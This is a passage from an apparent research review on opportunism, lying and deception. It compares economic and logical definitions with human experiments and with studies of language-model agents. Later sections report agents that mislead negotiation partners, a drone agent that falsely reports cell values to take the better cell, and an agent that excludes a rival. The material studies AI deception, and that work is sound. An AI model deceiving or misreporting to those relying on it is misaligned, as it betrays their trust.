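Passing in 36 sets is a better result than it seems, because choices made by tossing a coin would fit a single ranking of seven items only about once in 400 tries. But swapping which description came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the answers, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For three of them, though, the averaged ranking matched none of the separate sets.

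Mazeika and colleagues also average over the two orders of the options. This is a reasonable way to cancel a bias towards whichever option comes first, but the average may not predict a model's answer to a particular question. Wasson and colleagues ran the models without reasoning before the answer, so their results may not carry over to models that do reason first.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, improving the outcome should not make the model less likely to choose it. They had 16 model configurations compare every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. On average, the likelihood of choosing the outcome rose without a dip in only 59.5% of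 the seven-step sequences, although the models ordered the versions correctly 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly.

This test is strict because a single dip in six steps counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a chance of about 8% at each step would produce the average result. The sequences mostly rose, so a noisy utility function still describes the choices fairly well, but an exact one does not. Larger models did not reliably score higher. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%. Reasoning raised those scores to 58.6% and 74.3%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

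A strict ranking also requires transitive preferences, so this kind of inconsistency is not an argument for one. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) reports preference cycles among broad values such as self-direction, conformity and stimulation in nearly all the models it covers. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports that models' priorities shifted between abstract questions and concrete conflicts. Neither a single fixed ranking nor a single set of weights would capture that shift.

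Models do better when the options are already numerical. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and risk. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and every model was risk-averse. The order of preference was fairly stable, but moving an option within the menu, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. This is a problem for exchange rates that depend on strength of preference.

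A utility that predicts choices may also fail to predict other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions. But in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of seven models' held-out choices, then offered the models outcomes they ranked high or low as rewards for good writing. Judges who did not know which reward had been offered preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time.

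## Which acts count as opportunistic

All the main definitions of opportunism cover the seller who stays silent about a cracked cup. They disagree once a detail changes, for instance if the buyer wants an ornament or the seller never noticed the crack. Four tests capture most of the disagreement:

| Test | An act is opportunistic if |
|---|---|
| Guile | the agent seeks a gain through deliberate deceit |
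| Ignorance | the agent knows that it will gain and the other party will lose, and knows that the other party does not know this |
| Expense | the agent gains and the other party loses |
| Norm | the agent gains by doing something the rules forbid |

The guile test is Williamson's definition, and the ignorance test is the 2019 definition in logic. The expense test depends only on the effects in the 2019 definition, regardless of what anyone knows. Luo uses the norm test for monitoring.

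### Eight cases

Unless a case says otherwise, the market forbids selling a damaged cup without mentioning the damage.

1. *Broken cup.* The seller hides the crack from a buyer who wants to drink from the cup.
2. *Display.* The buyer wants an ornament. The seller hides the crack because a buyer who knew about it would pay five euros instead of ten.
3. *Hold-up.* A supplier has spent 6 on a part that only one customer can use. The customer openly forces the price down from the agreed 8 to 5.
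4. *Lowered price.* Everyone knows that one cup in five is broken, and nobody expects sellers to say which. Buyers therefore pay 8 for a cup that would be worth 10 if it were sound. This buyer gets a broken one.
5. *Visible loss.* The buyer paid last week and agreed to take whichever cup arrived. The seller hands over one with an obvious crack. The factory pays the seller two euros for each cracked cup passed on, but the buyer does not know that.
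6. *Permitted harm.* This is the first case again, in a market whose rules allow silence.
7. *Accident.* The seller believes the cracked cup is sound.
8. *Silence after the sale.* The seller discovers the crack while the buyer can still return the cup, and says nothing until the deadline passes.

| Case | Guile | Ignorance | Expense | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken cup | yes | yes | yes | yes |
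| Display | yes | no | no | yes |
| Hold-up | no | no | yes, measured from the agreed price | yes, if the price was binding |
| Lowered price | yes, if silence is enough | yes | yes, for this buyer | no |
| Visible loss | no | yes | yes | no |
| Permitted harm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Accident | no | no | yes | yes |
| Silence after the sale | yes | only if waiting changes something | only if waiting changes something | only if waiting changes something |

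The visible loss counts as opportunistic under the 2019 definition because the buyer knows about the loss but not about the seller's gain. This ignorance does not help the seller, because the buyer has to take the cup anyway. Requiring the buyer to be unaware of the loss itself would exclude this case but still include the ordinary broken cup. Neither version requires the ignorance to affect the outcome. A thief who robs a sleeping person too weak to resist meets both, even though the victim could not have stopped the theft if awake.

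The expense test is much too broad by itself, because it would make most competition opportunistic. A trader who sets up the next stall and sells better cups gains customers at a neighbour's expense, without lying or breaking a rule.

In the lowered-price case, four buyers in five gain 2 and the fifth loses 8, so buyers break even as a group. Whether the fifth buyer is a victim depends on whether one looks at that sale or at the whole market. The marketing researchers Wathne and Heide (2000), in *Opportunism in Interfirm Relationships*, do not count cheating as opportunism if the terms already take it into account. Their example is a manufacturer that expects shoddy work from a supplier and cuts the supplier's pay by the cost of that work. The cut covers the manufacturer's whole cost, whereas the cup buyer's discount covers only the average cost.

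### Losses compared with what?

The logical models compare the state just before an act with the state just after it. In several of the cases, a different comparison changes whether the act counts as opportunistic.

Just before the hold-up, the supplier is 6 out of pocket and has a part that nobody else wants. Selling it for 5 leaves the supplier only 1 out of pocket, so the customer's act makes the supplier better off in terms of money in hand. The supplier loses 3 only compared with the agreed price of 8. A modeller can represent this loss by giving the supplier the value "I am owed 8", which the renegotiation makes false.

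The ornament buyer wanted a pretty cup and now has one, so the sale demotes none of the buyer's values. But if the right comparison is with a sale by an honest seller, who would have charged five euros less, this buyer loses too.

Silence after the sale is harder to fit into the 2019 model. Doing nothing leaves the state unchanged, so no value can become true or false, and nobody can gain or lose. Treating inaction as an action, as Luo suggests, is not enough unless the state also changes. The passing of a refund deadline changes the state by making "I can still get my money back" false for the buyer and "the money is mine to keep" true for the seller. The model can therefore cover silence if the modeller includes time limits or something similar in the states.

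### Active and passive opportunism

Firms that depend on each other for years can cheat in many ways besides hiding a defect. Wathne and Heide classify these by whether a firm does something it should not or fails to do something it should, and by whether circumstances have changed since the agreement.

| | Circumstances unchanged | Circumstances changed |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Evasion: a franchisee neglects the chain's quality standards | Refusal to adapt: independent bottlers reject a soft-drink company's new products and promotions |
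| Active | Violation: a dealer sells in a territory that its contract puts off limits | Forced renegotiation: the bottlers demand special concessions before they will take part |

The distinction between passive and active opportunism also applies before a contract begins. The car-seat maker Lear reportedly took on a Ford contract that it knew it could not fulfil, without revealing how few qualified engineers it had, which would be passive. Suppliers accused José Ignacio López, the head of purchasing at General Motors, of exaggerating rivals' bids to make the suppliers bid lower, which would be active.

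Both kinds can exploit a victim who lacks information or one who is locked in, meaning that the victim cannot leave the relationship without losing money. A locked-in franchisor may see that a franchisee's kitchen is dirty and still have to put up with it. Refusals to adapt and forced renegotiations generally depend on lock-in, so the ignorance test misses most of the acts in the right-hand column.

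Wathne and Heide count exploiting a locked-in partner as opportunism only if it breaks a norm of that relationship. The norm need not be in the contract, but both parties must share it. Without a shared norm, Wathne and Heide regard even a very hard bargain as ordinary self-interest. They also exclude changes that both sides agree to, cases where the victim receives compensation, and honest disagreements about what a contract means.

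An example from Wathne and Heide shows how hard this test can be to apply. Franchisees of the restaurant chain Taco Bell had invested heavily in their outlets when the company introduced Taco Bell Express, a line of small stands with a limited menu. No contract forbade the stands, but according to an analysis Wathne and Heide cite, they shifted profits from the franchisees to the company. Wathne and Heide argue that the move went against the parties' initial expectations, because the franchisees had been willing to invest. But the investments are evidence only of what the franchisees expected. The company may never have shared that expectation, in which case there was no norm to break.

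Whether opportunism is active or passive also matters to its victims. *Passive and Active Opportunism in Interorganizational Exchange* (Seggie, Griffith and Jap, 2013) uses two experiments and a field study to examine how firms' responses to the two forms differ and how each erodes satisfaction with a relationship.

### What shared values rule out

Two agents with the same value system cannot behave opportunistically towards each other under the 2019 definition, because the same change cannot be a gain for one and a loss for the other. This holds regardless of what either agent knows, so it rules out every act that passes the expense test, including open ones such as hold-up.

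It does not rule out deceit or rule-breaking. Suppose two fundraisers care only that the children's hospital has money. If one lies to the other to get a donation, both would consider the result an improvement. If one of them sells a cracked cup against the market's rules and gives the hospital the money, the sale also passes the norm test, because it promotes the seller's value.

The result does not cover two people who each want money for themselves, because their values are different formulas:

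| Formula | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| The seller has money | false | true |
| The buyer has money | true | false |

The logic has no word for "I", so a formula is true or false in a state no matter who is judging. If the logic had such a word, the buyer and seller could both value "I have money", but that shared formula could be true for the buyer and false for the seller in the same state, and the proof would no longer work. The result therefore holds only for agent-neutral values. Two copies of a trading program, each written to increase its own balance, may still cheat each other.

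By contrast, if the buyer is the seller's mother and cares only that her child has money, the two have the same aim, so by her own values she loses nothing when she pays ten euros for a cracked cup.

The agents must also rank their values in the same order. Suppose two treasurers of a charity both want to fund the hospital and the school, but one ranks the hospital higher and the other ranks the school higher. If the first secretly moves the school's only grant to the hospital, the result is better by the first treasurer's ranking and worse by the second's. Under the 2019 definition this is opportunism, although neither treasurer gains personally.

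### Lying, withholding and half-truths

Logicians have also defined several kinds of dishonesty. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use a logic with operators for what an agent believes, what it intends and what it communicates. In words, four of their definitions are:

```
lie            a tells b that p, believes that p is false,
               and intends b to believe p
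bullshit       a tells b that p, without believing either
               that p is true or that it is false
withholding    a believes p, does not tell b,
               and intends b not to believe p
half-truth     a tells b something that a believes, intending b to
               draw a conclusion that a believes is false
```

A seller who knows about the crack and says "this cup is sound" is lying. One who says so without having looked is bullshitting, a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A seller who keeps quiet to hide the crack is withholding information, and one who says "this came from the best pottery in town", hoping the buyer will infer that it is sound, is telling a half-truth.

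Sakama and colleagues recommend that an agent lie only if nothing milder will work. They prefer half-truths to withholding, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to lies. They reason that someone willing to lie is probably also willing to do the other three, so a proven liar deserves the least trust. However, the buyer of the cracked cup loses the same ten euros in every case, so a definition based on gains and losses gives no reason to rank the four acts.

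None of the four definitions requires the speaker to gain or the hearer to lose. Sakama and colleagues imagine a medical robot that does not tell a patient the true state of affairs, which may well be for the patient's good. Unlike the ignorance test, their definition of withholding requires an intention about the other's beliefs. A seller who knows that the buyer has missed the crack, but would not mind if they noticed it, is not withholding in this sense, though the sale can still pass the ignorance test.

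Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, instead treats a lie as an event that changes what the hearer believes. Before the lie, the speaker believes that p is false. If the lie succeeds, the hearer afterwards believes that p is true. Suppose a seller says that a cup is sound to a buyer who already believes it is cracked. Van Ditmarsch models three possible reactions:

- The buyer believes whatever anyone says, and ends up with contradictory beliefs.
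- The buyer ignores the seller and goes on believing that the cup is cracked.
- The buyer gives up the earlier belief and now thinks the cup is sound.

This logic uses belief because lies produce false beliefs. The 2019 model of opportunism represents only knowledge, so it cannot distinguish a buyer who has heard a lie about the cup from one who has heard nothing, since neither knows about the crack. Luo does not simply adopt a logic of lying, because a model of opportunism must also describe how the act changes the physical situation, such as who has the cup and the money.

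According to van Ditmarsch, silence can also be a lie if everybody knows when a person ought to act. In a market where sellers always point out cracks, saying nothing about a cracked cup is as good as saying that it is sound. Where sellers never point them out, silence tells the buyer nothing, so it is merely unhelpful.

Ethicists also distinguish lying from deception. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* gives conditions that together make a statement a lie. One is that the speaker assures others, at least implicitly, that the statement is true. A trader who shouts "finest cups in the world" probably gives no such assurance.

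### Deception by AI agents

Researchers who study AI systems usually define deception by the beliefs it produces. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition covers a program that regularly misleads its opponents to win a game, even if losing does them no harm.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception in a way that a program can check in a causal diagram of a game. Agent S deceives agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the statement, and S does not believe it. In the example, a defender who may be strong or weak chooses whether to defend or retreat, and a second player then decides whether to attack. A weak defender who chooses to defend deceives the second player if that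 player wrongly believes the defender is strong and therefore does not attack. The method infers beliefs and intentions from behaviour. Roughly, S intends an outcome if that outcome gives S sufficient reason to choose its policy over another.

*AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as Park and colleagues' paper, defines deception without reference to intention. Under this definition, a deceptive signal causes beliefs that conflict with the sender's own and change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. These beliefs may turn out to be true.

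| Definition | The other party | The agent's intention | Must the agent gain? | Must the other lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunism, 2019 | does not know of the gain and the loss | assumed | yes | yes |
| Lie, Sakama and colleagues | may believe anything | to make the other believe the statement | no | no |
| Lie, van Ditmarsch | believes the lie if it succeeds | left out | no | no |
| Deception, Park and colleagues | has a false belief | to pursue something other than the truth | no | no |
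| Deception, *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* | has a false belief | to cause the other's decision | no | no |
| Deception, *AI Deception* | has a belief that conflicts with the agent's | left out | yes | no |

Opportunism and deception can therefore occur separately. A buyer with no opinion about whether a cup is sound has no false belief about it, so selling the cup without mentioning a defect may be opportunistic without being deceptive. Conversely, suppose a seller falsely says that a good cup is the last one left, and the buyer hurries to buy it and enjoys it for years. The seller has gained by deceiving the buyer, but the sale is not opportunistic because the buyer has lost nothing.

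### Blame, prediction and detection

Whether a seller deserves blame depends on what the seller knew and intended. The guile test takes this into account and rightly excludes the accident. But it also excludes the customer who breaks a promise openly, so a fair account of blame would include knowingly breaking a norm. Blame also depends on what else the agent could have done. Luo notes that selling the broken cup still counts as opportunism under the earliest definition even if the seller had no other option. People sometimes leave themselves no other option on purpose, and Luo suggests that the whole sequence of actions leading up to that point may then be the opportunistic behaviour.

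To predict opportunistic acts, a forecaster needs conditions that can be checked beforehand. The ignorance test is useful because it lists what each party must know and value. If the seller does not care about the buyer, the buyer's loss will not influence what the seller does. That loss matters to the forecaster mainly for deciding which predicted acts are worth preventing. Between firms, a forecaster should also check which firm is locked into the relationship, since its partner may exploit that without hiding anything.

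The norm test is the most practical for detection. Suppose an inspector finds twelve sales in which the seller broke the rules by not mentioning a crack. In eight of them, the seller knew about the crack and hid it, and two of those buyers wanted ornaments. In the other four, the seller had not noticed the crack, and one of those buyers wanted an ornament.

| Test | Sales that count | What the inspector has to find out |
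|---|---|---|
| Norm | 12 | whether the cup was cracked, what the seller said and who got the money |
| Expense | 9 | also what the buyer wanted |
| Guile | 8 | also what the seller knew and intended |
| Ignorance | 6 | also what the buyer wanted and what each party knew |

The inspector can establish the first number from the cups, the receipts and what was said at the stall. But half of those twelve sales fail the ignorance test, and an inspector who relied on the norm test would treat four careless sellers as cheats. If the market allowed silence, that inspector would find no violations.

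*AI Deception* omits intention for a similar reason, so that researchers can test for deception without first settling whether a model has mental states. It still allows definitions based on intention when a system's goals are explicit or its internal reasoning suggests that it is strategically manipulating someone.

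## How often agents take the opportunity to gain at another's expense

Williamson's theory of the firm assumes that some people cheat when they can. Critics have argued for decades over how many do, and over whether a theory of management should start from that assumption. Experiments have since measured lying between strangers, and researchers now run similar tests on AI agents.

### The dispute over Williamson's assumption

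The management scholars Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran published the best-known attack in 1996, arguing that the theory is wrong as a general account of organizations and dangerous as advice to managers. They begin with a joke about two hikers who find a tiger near their tent. One reaches for his running shoes. The other says nobody can outrun a tiger, and the first replies that he only has to outrun his friend. Ghoshal and Moran object to the joke's assumptions, which they think help bring about the predicted outcome.

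In a firm, a manager who expects cheating would introduce close controls. Employees would take the controls as a sign of distrust, feel less loyalty, and cheat wherever the controls did not reach. The manager would discover this and tighten the controls. This argument is about the effects of assuming opportunism, not about how common it is, and it could hold even in a firm where most people cheat.

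Chao Chen, Mike Peng and Patrick Saparito argued in 2002 that people from individualist cultures are more prone to opportunism within their own group, while people from collectivist cultures are more prone to it when they deal with outsiders. If they are right, there is no single rate of opportunism to measure, because the rate depends on the agent's culture and on whether the partner belongs to the same group.

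In 1996, Kathleen Conner and C. K. Prahalad offered an explanation of firms that does not rely on opportunism. Suppose two honest potters disagree about which glaze will sell. If they work under a contract between equals, each follows their own judgement until the other persuades them or they renegotiate. If one employs the other, the employee has agreed in advance to follow instructions, so the employer's knowledge guides the work of both. Firms could therefore exist even if nobody cheated, so we can infer little from their existence about how common cheating is.

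Williamson had already answered the general objection in 1993 by arguing that a minority of cheats is enough. He said that opportunism goes unseen because many people are "well-socialized" and because firms have already arranged their contracts to discourage cheating.

The second reason makes the assumption hard to test by observing firms, because Williamson can explain a low rate of cheating by saying that safeguards prevent it, and Ghoshal and Moran can explain a high rate by saying that safeguards encourage it.

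Williamson also replied to sociologists such as Mark Granovetter, who held that trust comes mainly from social relations. He treats customs and norms, like contracts, as devices that restrain opportunism. But he sees no use for the word "trust" in business. A buyer who deals with a seller because the odds look good has made a calculation, and Williamson thinks that "calculated trust is a contradiction in terms".

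Twenty years later, in *Let's Give Opportunism the Proper Back Seat*, Lumineau and Verbeke (2016) called the criticism of Williamson's assumption credible but said that the critics had made little progress towards an alternative. They were responding to Nicolai Foss and Libby Weber, who attribute costly conflicts to people framing the same situation differently, without bad faith on either side.

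The claim that *some* people are opportunists is almost impossible to refute, so it is more useful to ask how many people will cheat a stranger, and for how much.

### Lying to a stranger

In 2005 the economist Uri Gneezy tested how often people take the opportunity to gain at another's expense, using a game for two people who never meet. The sender sees two ways of dividing some money, option A, which always pays the receiver more, and option B, which always pays the sender more. The sender then tells the receiver either that A will earn the receiver more or that B will, and the second message is a lie. The receiver chooses an option without seeing the amounts and never learns what the other would have paid.

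Gneezy ran three versions, with 75 pairs in each. He also had other people choose directly between the same payments, with no message and so no need to lie. Their choices had an 80% chance of taking effect, roughly the chance that a receiver would follow a message.

| Option A (sender, receiver) | Option B (sender, receiver) | Sender's gain from B | Receiver's loss from B | Senders who lied | People who chose B directly |
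|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

Lying fell by half between the first and second versions, when only the receiver's loss grew, and tripled between the second and third, when only the sender's gain grew. In every version, far fewer people were willing to lie for the money than to take it openly. About 78% of receivers followed the message, though in the third version this gave them the better option slightly less than half the time.

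Gneezy concluded that people weigh their own gain against the harm a lie does. Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik offered a simpler reading in 2009. In their view, there may be just two kinds of people, those who never lie and those who lie whenever they prefer the result. The last two columns allow a rough check. If the share of people who want option B is the same in both groups, then the share of those people who will lie for it is:

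```
36 / 66  =  55%
17 / 42  =  40%
52 / 90  =  58%
```

Hurkens and Kartik found that differences of this size could be due to chance. In their interpretation, the amounts affect whether someone wants the selfish outcome, but not whether a person who wants it will lie for it. The people who refuse to lie would then have something like a strict ranking of honesty above money, at least for sums up to ten dollars. Their own experiments could not rule out this interpretation either.

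A different kind of evidence counts against a sharp division between people who always lie and people who never do. *The aversion to lying* (Lundquist and colleagues, 2009) compared four versions of a game in which people could lie about private information. One version allowed no communication, one allowed free-form messages, and two offered ready-made promises of different strengths. People were more reluctant to tell a big lie than a small one, a sensitivity that someone who always or never lies would not show. They were also more reluctant to lie after a strong promise than after a weak one, and free-form messages produced the fewest lies.

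Counting false messages also misses some deceit. Matthias Sutter pointed out in 2009 that a sender who expects not to be believed can deceive by telling the truth. Such a sender has the same aim as a liar, but Gneezy would count the message as honest.

A successful lie in Gneezy's game is opportunistic by the guile test. The ignorance test is harder to apply, because the 2019 logical definition compares the states before and after the act. A receiver who gets $5 is richer than before the game and loses only by comparison with option A. To count the lie as opportunistic, a modeller would have to include a value such as "I can still get the larger sum", which the lie makes false.

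### What an average rate of lying means

Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The truth about lies*, pooled 558 experiments with about 44,000 choices. They included only experiments with real rewards in which people decided once, anonymously and with no risk of punishment. The experiments used four kinds of task:

| Task | How people can cheat | Who usually loses | Estimated share who lied |
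|---|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | Send a false message | the receiver | 51% |
| Die roll | Report a higher number than they rolled | no identifiable person | 52% |
| Puzzles | Claim more solutions than they found | no identifiable person | 48% |
| Coin flip | Report the winning side | no identifiable person | 30% |

Only the first task comes close to opportunism, because in the others the money usually comes from the experimenter. The first row covers 165 experiments and 9,243 choices.

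The die rolls and puzzles also show how much people cheat. If a die paid a dollar per point, honest reports would average $3.50 and the maximum would be $6. Actual reports averaged the equivalent of $4.24. In the puzzle tasks, people falsely claimed to have solved only 17% of the puzzles they had failed. Many cheats evidently take less than they could, which pure payoff maximization does not predict when there is no risk of punishment.

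Larger rewards were associated with more lying in the sender–receiver games, much as Gneezy had found, but not in the tasks without a receiver. Participants were more dishonest in laboratory studies than in field studies. Across all four tasks, men's cheating scores were only about 4 points higher than women's. Anna Dreber and Magnus Johannesson had reported in 2008 that 55% of men and 38% of women sent false messages, but two later attempts to reproduce the gap failed.

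Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) argue in *Meaningless Means #3* that averages like the 51% mostly reflect which experiments researchers happened to run, so 51% should not be read as the natural rate of lying. Their best example is a coin-flip study in which one team offered people a Lindt chocolate for reporting the right colour, in 16 countries and under three conditions. The meta-analysis counted this as 48 experiments, in which 18% of people lied on average. Counting the study once would raise the average for coin flips from 30% to 35%.

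They also found a study that the meta-analysis had recorded as 100% dishonest. Its participants chose between a game in which cheating was impossible and a less generous one in which it was easy. Only 47% chose the second game, and all of them cheated.

Gerlach and colleagues accepted several corrections and found that they barely changed the gap between coin flips and die rolls. They also agreed that their averages represent the experiments done so far. Joe and colleagues did not examine the sender–receiver games, but the same objection applies there. The rates in Gneezy's three versions alone range from 17% to 52%, so a researcher could change the average a lot by choosing different payments.

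The samples were also narrow. Students made 63% of the choices, the median age was 24, and most of the experiments took place in the United States, Germany and other rich Western countries. The data are therefore a weak test of Chen, Peng and Saparito's claim about culture, since testing it would require people from different cultures to deal with both insiders and outsiders.

Research on what makes people more or less honest may also be unreliable. In *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, Bartoš examined 286 test statistics from 99 articles and estimated that few of the results would replicate and that many studies were missing from the literature. Of the 61 articles with more than one test statistic, 11 had results that looked too good to be true. These problems cast more doubt on particular claims about what causes honesty or dishonesty than on the finding that many people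 lie and many do not.

That finding supports part of each side's case. Roughly half of the senders tell the truth even when a lie would earn them more, although the experiments remove the safeguards that Williamson credits with keeping most opportunism in check. A theory that assumed universal cheating would therefore be badly wrong. But the other half are too many for a manager to ignore, and they are not a small minority.

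The people who cheat do not seem to be a fixed group. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, Ralph Hertwig says that dishonesty "is not simply an individual characteristic" but depends on the situation and its temptations. This fits Williamson's earlier remark, that most people have their price, better than his later picture of a predatory minority.

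### Asking firms about their partners

Researchers rarely get to observe firms cheating, so most evidence about opportunism between buyers and suppliers comes from questionnaires. A purchasing manager might rate from 1 to 7 how true it is that a supplier exaggerates its difficulties or breaks promises. Jody Crosno and Robert Dahlstrom combined studies of opportunism between firms in a 2008 meta-analysis.

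Combining ratings produces correlations, for instance between how opportunistic a partner seems and some other feature of the relationship, but not a rate of opportunism. If suppliers score 3 out of 7 on average, that score doesn't show what share of them cheated, or how often.

The ratings also depend on what the victim noticed, so well-concealed cheating is less likely to appear in a survey. A buyer may also mistake an accident for cheating. Suppose that 20 of 100 suppliers hide defects, and customers catch 8 of these suppliers. Another 10 suppliers send bad goods by mistake, and their customers assume they were cheated. The survey total is 18 cheats, which is close to the true number of 20, but 10 of those 18 are innocent and 12 real cheats are left out.

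Asking the suppliers about their own conduct would not solve the problem, because those with something to hide have a reason to lie on the form too. The correlations can also mislead. When one manager rates both a partner's honesty and the success of the relationship, a recent quarrel can lower both ratings and make them seem connected even if opportunism did no damage.

Experiments with software agents avoid some of these problems. The researcher knows exactly what each agent has been told, can compare its messages with the truth, and can repeat a negotiation as often as the budget allows.

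### Agents that know the other side's limit

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* describes a negotiation between two language-model agents, a supplier and a purchaser. Only the supplier is given the production cost, and only the purchaser is given the maximum it can pay. The supplier goes first, and they have ten rounds to agree on a price. Both are instructed to close the deal, the supplier at the highest feasible price and the purchaser at the lowest.

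The experiment used two pairs of numbers, a cost of 40 with a limit of 120 and a cost of 70 with a limit of 150. In both cases there is a surplus of 80 to divide. The researchers then gave the supplier one of four levels of knowledge about the purchaser:

1. nothing extra
2. a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry
3. confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier
4. the same, plus the purchaser's exact limit

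The supplier's share of the surplus peaked at the fourth level, at 56% (a price of 84.80) with the first pair of numbers and 68% (a price of 124.40) with the second. The share did not rise steadily with more knowledge. The vague hint slightly lowered it with the first pair and raised it with the second. At the third level, negotiations with the second pair almost always failed. There were only three runs per condition, so these ups and downs may just be noise.

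The result looks more like hard bargaining than opportunism. The supplier was told to seek the highest price, and the result does not depend on it lying. Even at 124.40, the purchaser pays 25.60 less than its limit, so it is better off than with no deal. It is worse off only compared with a negotiation in which the supplier knew less.

The paper's formal definition of exploitation requires the informed agent to gain while collective welfare falls. If collective welfare means total surplus, a high price does not reduce it, because the price only moves money from the purchaser to the supplier. A failed negotiation does reduce total surplus, but then the supplier gains nothing either. The result does fit the paper's looser verbal definition, since the purchaser does worse.

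In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) ran a larger test and got nearly the opposite result. In each round, a buyer and a seller sent each other a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. If they had not traded after six rounds, both got nothing. The goods were ten cheap items such as rice and soap. Each of five models played against a copy of itself 80 times under each of four conditions, in which both sides, only the buyer, only the seller, or neither knew the other's price limit.

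Game theory predicts that when only one side knows the other's limit, that side will take most of the surplus. In every model, it got less than half:

| Model | Seller's share when only the seller is informed | Buyer's share when only the buyer is informed | Seller's share when both are informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 31.8% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 35.1% | 43.6% |
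| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 36.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 33.4% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 34.5% | 42.6% |

The opening offers explain this result. In about two thirds of the negotiations, the uninformed agent opened with a price that the other side could not accept, as a tough negotiator might. The informed agent made a milder opening offer and then conceded more. Suppose the seller of a bag of rice can go no lower than $2.00 and the buyer no higher than $2.20. A seller who knows the buyer's limit might open at $2.20, while a buyer who does not know the seller's limit might open at $1.50. If both then concede at the same speed, the seller will soon reach $2.00, and most of the surplus will go to the buyer.

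The informed agents tried to mislead. In one negotiation, a seller that could accept $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. GPT-5.2, which acted as judge and knew both limits, rated honesty on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 4 means fully helpful. When only one side was informed, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. The uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, so they were a little too trusting but far from helpless. A second model ranked the experiments by honesty in almost the same order but gave different absolute scores, so the comparisons are more reliable than the scores themselves.

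These agents pass the guile test, even though their deceit earned them nothing. They fail the ignorance test because both sides gain from a trade and the informed side gets the smaller share. Not all the scenarios encouraged greed. For example, the rice seller's description lists its aims as competitive prices and "a modest profit".

Several differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. The supplier made the first offer and had explicit orders to get the highest price, while the agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* moved at the same time. *Used Car Salesbots?* is the better evidence on how much current models gain from an informational advantage, because it ran 80 negotiations per model and condition instead of three. Agents might still benefit from such an advantage under a different bargaining procedure.

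### Misreporting to a partner

A second experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* comes closer to opportunism. Two simulated drones explore a grid whose cells are worth between −1 and 2 points. The first drone sees the whole map and tells the second what the target cells are worth. The second chooses a cell based on that report, and the first then takes one of the remaining cells. Both drones are instructed to maximize the team's score first and their own second, and the first is not told to lie.

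In eight runs of four rounds each, the first drone gave false values for 72 of 128 cells, or 56%. Every run contained false reports. In one round, it reported a cell worth 1 as worth 2 and a cell worth 2 as worth 0. The second drone took the cell worth 1, which looked better, and the first took the cell worth 2.

| | First drone | Second drone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| True report, second drone takes the best cell | 1 | 2 | 3 |
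| False report | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The deception leaves the team's score unchanged, so it does not conflict with the first instruction, and it serves the second. It passes the guile test. It also passes the ignorance test if compared with a truthful report, because the second drone cannot check the map and does not know what it has missed. Both drones strictly rank the team's score first, but the lower value, "my own score", means a different score for each drone, so their aims conflict whenever the team's score is tied.

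The 56% counts every wrong value, including some that did not benefit the first drone. In another round, the drone reported a hazard worth −1 as a cell worth 1, which could have lost the team points if its partner had gone there. All eight runs also used the same objectives, so they give no baseline for how often the drone would misreport values when it had nothing to gain. Some of the 72 errors may be plain mistakes, although the frequent swaps between 1 and 2 suggest a strategy. The 56% cannot be compared with the 51% for human senders, because it is a share of reports, not of agents.

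In a third experiment, no agent had private information about the rules or the queue. Agents A, B and C each needed ten hours on a shared computer, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage of its work could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A used this power, always to move C ahead of B, who was next in line. When moving someone up cost nothing, A and C tended to use all the cheap hours between them. B would then have had to pay $900 for the expensive hours to complete its first stage, and it had only $180.

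A's reasoning often mentioned "creating an ally". Acting for that reason is open exclusion for gain, which passes the expense test but not the ignorance test. At other times, A reasoned that the move would unsettle its competitors without changing its own profit. This is not opportunism by any of the tests, because A expects to gain nothing.

| Experiment | What the agents were told to seek | Best description |
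|---|---|---|
| Supplier and purchaser | the best price for themselves, and a deal | hard bargaining with better information |
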